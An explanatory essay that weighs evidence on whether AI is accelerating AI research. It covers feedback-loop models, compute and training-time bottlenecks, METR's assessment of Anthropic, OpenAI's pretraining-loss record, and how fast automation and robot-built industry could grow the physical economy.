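All four central values of *r*, including the one below 1, give a thousandfold improvement within two years. Much of the speed comes from the initial jump to one doubling a month. If full automation brought no jump and the first doubling still took six months, the same improvement would take between 1.7 and 10 years. How much faster research becomes on the day AI takes it over is therefore as important as whether *r* is above 1, though the debate about *r* can distract from it.

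Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, before full automation. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Reports from AI engineers suggest a rise of only about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by about half. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably can't sustain itself yet, although it seems to be getting stronger.

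### How far could it go?

Davidson's 2023 model, which gave the three-year takeoff described earlier, included growth in spending and better chips as well as software. It also covered the period when AI can do only some of the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which Davidson wrote with Tom Houlden in 2025, leaves out spending, chips and the period of partial automation to treat software more carefully. The main unknowns in its model are the initial speed-up, the value of *r*, the distance to the limits of software, and how much researchers working in parallel get in one another's way.

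Davidson and Houlden guess that a software explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A year of progress here means total progress at recent rates, from both better software and more computing power, so software alone would have to match the combined gains.

Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year, and a common estimate for algorithmic progress is about three times a year. Multiplied together, these give 12 to 15 times a year. To match three years of that progress, software alone would have to improve roughly 1,700 to 3,400 times, or about 11 doublings. Matching ten years would take an improvement of at least 60 billion times, or about 36 doublings. If *r* stayed at 1.2 and the first doubling took a month, all 36 would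 take only nine months. It is harder to know whether software on fixed hardware has that many doublings left.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas for better algorithms by training models, which takes compute (the computing power used to train, run and experiment with AI). If a company gains a million AI researchers but its chips can still run only a hundred large experiments at once, most of the researchers will spend their time waiting.

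Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research output however many researchers are added. An explosion would then be possible only if each advance made the next so much easier that even a fixed team of humans could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

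They collected data on staff, wages, computing prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, so the companies' choices should show how readily they replaced one with the other. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that compute wouldn't hold back an intelligence explosion.

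But the leading models also became much larger. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to that size, progress depends on how many near-full-size experiments they can run. Using this number instead, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

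The same spending pattern can suggest either that compute can replace research staff or that it can't. Suppose wages double, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and a leading model comes to need a hundred times as many calculations, so a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Suppose a company also spends a larger share of its research budget on compute. If research depends on raw computing power, the company bought more compute because it had become cheaper, and used it in place of staff. But if research depends on full-size experiments, the company spent more because those experiments had become more expensive and it couldn't do without them.

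Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they say this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently.

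Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm let a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But the same algorithm would let companies train much better models, so the number of experiments they could run at the scale of their best models wouldn't rise. Their argument holds only if researchers can learn what they need from smaller models.

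Small experiments can sometimes predict how much larger models will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If researchers can always extrapolate that far, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that large gain happens only once. For further gains, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. They might do so by planning tests more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and catching errors before they waste a run.

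Some evidence suggests that past software progress relied on making models larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that the efficiency of the main phase of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier models, but only 1.5 a year for small ones. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, these rates give an *r* of about 1.1 for frontier models and 0.5 for small ones. The difference is about as large as the cut Eth and Davidson made for fixed hardware, so their adjustment looks reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test, in which AI companies could randomly vary how much AI labour and compute their research teams get.

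### Training takes time

The main training run for a leading model can take several months, which sets a minimum for Ord's generation time unless the runs get shorter.

Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a two-month run can take a third as long while training a model ten times larger. Repeating this gives runs of 60, 20, 7 and 2 days, which together take about three months. About a third of the progress, counted in doublings, goes into shortening runs instead of making models more capable. They therefore expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

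But the example requires a 30-fold gain in every generation. At the recent pace of one doubling every six months, each gain would take about two and a half years. Shorter training runs therefore help only if AI has already made research much faster.

Researchers can also avoid long training runs by improving a model's instructions, tools or final training without starting again. A company that expects its model to be out of date within weeks has good reason to finish its runs sooner. Even if no run could take less than a month, twelve runs in a year that each doubled efficiency would improve it 4,096-fold.

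### The last human tasks

Eth and Davidson's loop starts when AI can do every research task. Before that, there may be a long period when AI does nearly all of them. If 95% of the work became instantaneous and people took as long as before to do the other 5%, research would speed up at most 20-fold. Thorstad makes this point about algorithms, which can run at most ten times faster if a tenth of their steps can't be sped up.

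The work that is not yet automated limits how much research can speed up. This limit could prevent a runaway but still allow a fast takeoff, since a 20-fold speed-up would fit ten years of research into six months. The limit matters much more early on, because research can go at most twice as fast when half of the work is automated.

The limit of 20 also assumes that AI work can never make up for missing human work, but sometimes it can. A team short of expert judgement might have AI develop all ten versions of an idea instead of asking an expert to choose one. Under Tadepalli's central estimate of how far tasks can replace one another, the same 5% of human work would allow a speed-up of about 2,000 times, though only with unlimited AI labour.

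The human share would also keep shrinking. The AI evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. One doubling would cut a human share of 5% to 2% and raise the simple limit from 20-fold to 50-fold. The length has recently doubled about every four months, but just under half of that growth came from software, so a doubling would take about nine months on fixed hardware at the same pace of research.

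This calculation treats long tasks as the hard ones. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan instead expects the remaining human work to be difficult because it is hard to describe. Once people understand a task well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI, but someone still has to do the essential work between tasks. He points to programming, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

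This is good evidence that automating a high percentage of tasks doesn't by itself bring a proportional speed-up. It also casts doubt on Tadepalli's high figure for capability returns, because METR's tests use tasks that someone has already specified. It is weaker evidence about later progress, since future AI might also learn to do the work between tasks.

Uneven progress could also produce a short burst of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe an algorithm with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computing power, cutting one part's use to zero only doubles the algorithm's efficiency. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other part.

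### Does success in mathematics carry over?

AI learns most easily when a computer can score its answers. A computer can quickly check a proof or test code, but it can't immediately determine whether a research direction was worth choosing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with making existing models run efficiently than with designing new kinds of model. They also consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other valuable work. That would be a software explosion, but it wouldn't produce superintelligence in the usual sense.

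Naam, a futurist and novelist, makes the sceptical case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). Naam accepts that AI is already superhuman in narrow areas and expects very rapid progress, but argues that real research is harder than benchmarks. Maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and may itself require better AI. Naam calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

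That gap is much larger than the one between 9% and 15%, even though Naam uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all the co-authors belong. Another method in Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives a gap closer to Naam's. It uses the share of the research budget spent on running AI to estimate how much a better AI adds to research. If that share were 10%, each point on the index would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, a tenth to a fifth of what is needed. Companies don't publish the share, and it is probably rising fast. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the part of its research compute used for running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

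The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to the opposite conclusion two months later in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

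Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject and value many proofs mainly for the theories they lead to. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better or cheaper model. Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability.

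Patel's main example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many already knew about its central idea. A system that persistently combined ideas from neighbouring fields might have found it sooner. Patel's claim is only about AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work.

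Naam and Patel agree that AI is extremely good at well-defined problems, but disagree about whether AI research consists mostly of them. In September, Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. That view is harder to maintain since METR found in November that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed. But because the finding concerns well-defined tasks, it doesn't settle whether they make up most of AI research.

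I think Patel is right that AI research has a clearer measure of success than most sciences. The comparison with mathematics is weaker when it comes to the compute needed for checking. Computers can easily check a million proofs, but a company with fixed hardware can't train a million large models to see which method works best. Sometimes a small test is enough, as with the original transformer, which its inventors trained in a few days on eight chips. If tests that small can identify most of the important ideas still to come, Patel's argument holds despite the shortage of compute.

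## What has been measured inside AI companies?

AI companies hold the best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. They can test models that nobody outside has used, count their own experiments and question their staff. Until recently, most of what outsiders knew came from the companies' own reports. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on unusual access, and OpenAI released four years of model training results.

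### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study its internal data and interview its staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

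METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some experts had forecast much less. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

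Outsiders have to take some of this evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose when it had done so. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

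### Reading a rate from an index

METR's main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Analysts plot each new model's score against its date and fit a line, whose slope is the rate of improvement in points per year. They measure acceleration by comparing the slopes before and after a chosen date.

The result can depend heavily on which models the analyst includes. On the public index, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1 in April 2025, GPT-5 Pro 150.3 that October, and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 the following March. Based on these three models alone, the rate of progress tripled, from 6.8 points a year before October to 20 afterwards. Starting instead with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.6 and is dated about two weeks before o3, raises the earlier rate to 10.9 points a year and reduces the speed-up to a little under twofold. Each score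 also has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus two points.

METR used more data, but its estimate is also sensitive to such choices. It found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

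The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores could be misleading instead.

Recent unreleased models helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but the recent internal models don't fit that account.

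"Twice as fast" is also a bigger change than it may seem, because the index is roughly logarithmic. At Cunningham and colleagues' 4.5 points per doubling of algorithmic efficiency, a steady rise in points means exponential growth in efficiency, and doubling the slope halves the doubling time. A company whose models had become ten times as efficient each year would now make them a hundred times as efficient each year.

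All of this concerns tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Research also includes choosing which experiment to run and noticing when a result is too good to be true, and both are hard to test. Progress can also differ between kinds of test. Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up on three of four measures, starting around the time the first reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training may not have focused on tasks set up like this. If so, the increase at Anthropic may be less than a doubling for the parts of research that least resemble its training tasks.

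### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A company can also speed up progress by buying more chips. METR reviewed Anthropic's data on training compute and was confident that faster compute growth didn't explain the acceleration, Lorica reports. By rough industry-wide figures, progress has usually been 12- to 15-fold a year, with better algorithms supplying about threefold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means 144- to 225-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, training compute would have to grow about 50- to 75-fold a year, which would be obvious in the company's records.

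METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the first rise in late 2025.

If the guess is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.) Overall progress combines better software with larger training runs. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and the contribution from larger training runs hasn't changed, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software supplied two-thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

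Software progress in turn needs both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that experiments haven't grown faster than before. Research labour then has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help each month. Cotra's final guess is that AI now multiplies research labour by about ten.

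Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve. This is fairly weak support, because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey partly for this reason.

Figures on code suggest a smaller effect. In July, METR (2026) examined a report that Anthropic staff were merging eight times as much code a day into the company's software. Writing code is only part of research, and AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. In one version of the calculation that allows for this, researchers are 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive. METR said even this could be too high, because AI might use twice as many lines to do the same job, and staff might be producing code that was barely worth writing or writing some of it for fun.

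AI may have become much more helpful between July and October, but experiments could also explain part of the difference between a factor of about 2.5 and a factor of ten. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI gives researchers more ideas to test, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. METR's point about training compute doesn't settle this, because compute for experiments can grow at a different rate from compute for the final model.

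Tadepalli uses an equation from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute for experiments held fixed, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If that compute triples too, labour only has to triple, which is much closer to the July figure. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. (When labour and compute grow in step, the equation gives labour 55% of the credit, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.)

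AI would still be the reason the company bought the extra compute, so someone could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. But the distinction matters for a software intelligence explosion, because a speed-up that needs ever more compute for experiments couldn't continue on fixed hardware.

Another way to judge AI's contribution is by how much of the work it does. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. If that work took people no time and AI didn't help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from AI's help with the other 74%, which people still direct more closely. OpenAI reported that the research compute it uses to run coding AI rose 100-fold in six months. This measures how much AI its researchers used, but not how much of their work the AI completed.

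### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, to meet it the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's work on AI research must plausibly be the cause.

Anthropic's earlier evidence on this subject was thin. In a February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. The staff survey behind the report was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

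The next report, in August, still rated the risk from automated research as low. But according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was less sure of this because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's main software. Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed.

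METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. This is less than two, as the public report said, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

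METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because a model can speed up research a great deal without being able to cause a disaster.

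In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as evidence that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and specifically not on what it had observed from current models. The policy covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without accepting that its current models had doubled the pace.

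### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different measure on 22 November. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in the test. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

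OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks most of what AI can do depends on the ability this number measures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that other training methods mostly make use of the intelligence that models gain by learning to predict. He wants AI developers to use the measure to compare models and agree on safety standards, and he accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors how its models compared with theirs.

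The table uses values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each value into the probability that a model would give the right token if it did equally well on every token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
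| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The probabilities change surprisingly little, given how much more the later models can do. When OpenAI published the figures, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That makes OpenAI's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 hard to evaluate.

The record covers 13 models that OpenAI tested on the same set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the training run, would suggest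 a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's overall progress became seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In those years OpenAI's models improved mainly through later stages of training and the shift to written reasoning, neither of which lowers the loss. The old rate was therefore low partly because loss didn't reflect most of the models' rapid improvement.

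A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may also have made early progress look slower. A model with a total loss of 900 on a file of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token. If a new method divides the same file into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.00. OpenAI switched to a new method with GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. Such an error could exaggerate the contrast between the two periods, but it wouldn't explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026, long after the switch. Ord worries that the whole curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

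The record also doesn't show why the loss fell. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute. Without that, readers can't distinguish the effect of larger training runs from that of better algorithms, or people's ideas from AI's. OpenAI could even have lowered this loss by training on more code, without improving its models' predictions of anything else. METR's assessment of Anthropic, even with its redactions, is better evidence about AI's contribution because METR could compare several possible causes.

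### One faster period

Both of METR's calculations compare the average rate of progress in one period with the average rate in another. They are good evidence that progress has sped up, but they can't show whether it is still speeding up. With so few models, two straight lines can fit the results about as well as a curve that keeps getting steeper.

On an index that works like a logarithm, a steeper straight line still means exponential growth, with a shorter doubling time. Growth is faster than exponential only if the line keeps getting steeper. Better software alone could cause that only if *r* were above 1, and neither calculation measures *r*.

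Suppose Anthropic's true rate is now twice the old one, and METR repeats its study in late 2027 with margins of error in the same proportion. METR would find a range of about 1.6 to 2.9 times the old rate if the rate had stayed the same, and 3.2 to 5.9 if it had doubled again, so it could just tell the two cases apart. But if the rate had risen by only a quarter, to 2.5 times the old one, the range would be about 2.0 to 3.7. That overlaps heavily with the range for an unchanged rate, and METR might need several more years to notice the difference.

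Progress can speed up without a feedback loop, as it did when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Within a few months, developers changed several things, including how they trained models and how much computing power the models used to answer a question. Changes like these can raise the rate of progress once, after which it stays at the new level. This earlier speed-up also complicates METR's comparison, because it falls within METR's baseline period.

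METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. A steady rate of progress wouldn't show that AI had stopped becoming more useful, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to contribute more each year just to hold progress at twice its old speed. Cotra's most dramatic extrapolation, which reaches superintelligence within a year, makes the stronger assumption that each gain in speed brings about the next.

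OpenAI's record includes one unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left this model out of their fit. If later models were on the same falling line, the faster pace would have continued. They would show that the pace was still increasing only if their losses were further below that line each time.

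## How quickly would faster AI progress change the physical economy?

Even if AI progress doubled in speed, factories, farms and hospitals wouldn't necessarily change any faster. Max More raised this objection in a 1998 reply to Vinge. He had no doubt that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

Besides waiting for its experiments, a very fast human-like mind would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that worked at their own pace. In More's view, a few such minds would make little difference, while millions working together would bring impressively fast improvements but no sudden break with the past. He pointed to computers, which businesses had used for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around them. He allowed that physical change could come sooner if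 advanced robots and nanotechnology already existed when superintelligence arrived.

### Experiments, construction, adoption and law

Some knowledge comes only from trying things in the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their development has taken more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials and tests of economic policies.

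Construction also takes time. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. New power supplies can take longer. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, projects that gas turbines and engines will meet most of the new demand from AI for the next two to five years, because new nuclear plants and long transmission lines take five to ten years to build.

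Firms then have to learn how to use what they have bought. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Law slows adoption most where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think this caution is often sensible. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. It had done well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

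Faster thinking does little to shorten these delays, but it can increase how much arrives after them. Suppose a new product takes two years to design and eight more to test, build and sell widely. If AI cut the design time to almost nothing, each product would arrive only about two years sooner. But if AI also produced ten times as many designs, after eight years ten times as many products would arrive each year, as long as there were enough test sites and factories. Delays limit growth more when each round has to finish before the next can start, as in Ord's generation times.

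### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. They say this would hold however fast AI methods improved, because companies would still have to turn the methods into products, and customers would have to change how they work. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one. Even with 40% of American adults using generative AI in August 2024, it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

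They also expect whatever AI automates to become cheap, so that people move to the work it can't do. In economists' models of this effect, the tasks hardest to automate limit total output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, cite a 2018 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which growth can stay modest even after machines take over nearly all tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much room such a limit leaves. Suppose humans keep a fraction *f* of all tasks, while AI does the others in unlimited quantity. Total output then rises by a factor of

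*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is a negative number that describes how well a surplus of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. The further *ρ* is below zero, the less a surplus helps. If humans keep 10% of tasks and *ρ* is −1, output rises 100-fold. Unlimited supplies of the other 90% raise it tenfold, and moving all the workers to the remaining tasks, which then get ten times as much labour, raises it tenfold again. The last column of the table shows the extreme case in which nothing can make up for a shortage, so the only gain comes from moving workers.

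| Share of tasks left to humans | Rise in output at *ρ* = −0.4 | at *ρ* = −2 | if no task can make up for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 36,000-fold | 89-fold | 20-fold |
| 10% | about 3,200-fold | 32-fold | 10-fold |
| 25% | 128-fold | 8-fold | 4-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu think the true values are close to the top two rows of the first column. Even the less favourable figures imply a transformed economy, so the hardest tasks limit output, but often at a very high level.

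The speed depends on how long automation takes. A 100-fold rise in output over 40 years averages 12% a year, but growth would start slower and then accelerate, because the tasks not yet automated limit total output. If AI takes over 2.5% of all tasks each year and *ρ* is −1, output grows about 5% in the first year. Growth doesn't pass 30% a year until AI does about 80% of tasks, after about 32 years. For most of that time, the economy would look much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

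The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the supply of AI work is unlimited. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of human workers. A large jump in output would therefore need many more chips, power stations and robots, and how quickly machines could build those is a separate question.

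### Robots that build robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They distinguish this "technology explosion" from an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories and robots make more factories and robots. New inventions would help the industrial explosion but aren't strictly necessary for it.

The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models and found that the industrial loop matters more for growth. In these models, fully automating production raises the growth rate dramatically, even if people still do all the research. Automating research speeds up the change but may not be enough to cause it on its own. A software intelligence explosion could therefore leave the physical economy growing at its old pace for some time.

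*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the industrial loop. Damon Binder, a researcher at the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work using today's production methods. He combines US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself.

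Suppose there is only one kind of machine, and $100 worth of these machines can make $61 worth of new ones a year, after covering materials and wear. If the new machines start work at once, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year and doubles in 1.1 years (0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.61). This is Binder's result for the whole economy if labour costs nothing and factories keep their present hours. Each row of the table adds another cost or delay to those above it.

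| What the estimate includes | Growth rate at present hours | Doubling time | Doubling time with round-the-clock shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Doubled costs of mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Waiting for equipment and buildings | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

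The cost of robots makes little difference because they would pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it would cover its price in about six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time at present hours would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years, before counting the other delays.

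Metals hardly limit growth either. Binder expects poorer ores to lower the growth rate by about 0.02. Energy is a more serious limit, because building an economy four times the present size by today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. With round-the-clock shifts and no construction delays, replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about 10 months to 17, and replacing them with solar power and batteries would lengthen it to 18. The solar figure assumes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this is too little for a reliable supply.

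The largest slowdown comes from people wanting to consume some of what the machines make, which roughly halves the growth rate. People could also remove this slowdown more easily than any other. If two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output within two years. Binder expects rivalry between countries to push reinvestment up. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all the extra goods if humans remained in control. Another gave the plausible but worrying answer that an arms race can absorb any amount of production.

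Some work might still need people. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the example of an economy in which humans must do one task in 20. Output could still grow 20-fold if everyone moved to that task. That is 4.3 doublings, which would take six to seven years at 1.5 years per doubling. But this assumes that any worker can learn the remaining task. If the task were maintaining the machines that print advanced chips, former drivers and accountants might not be much help, and a shortage of workers would limit growth far sooner.

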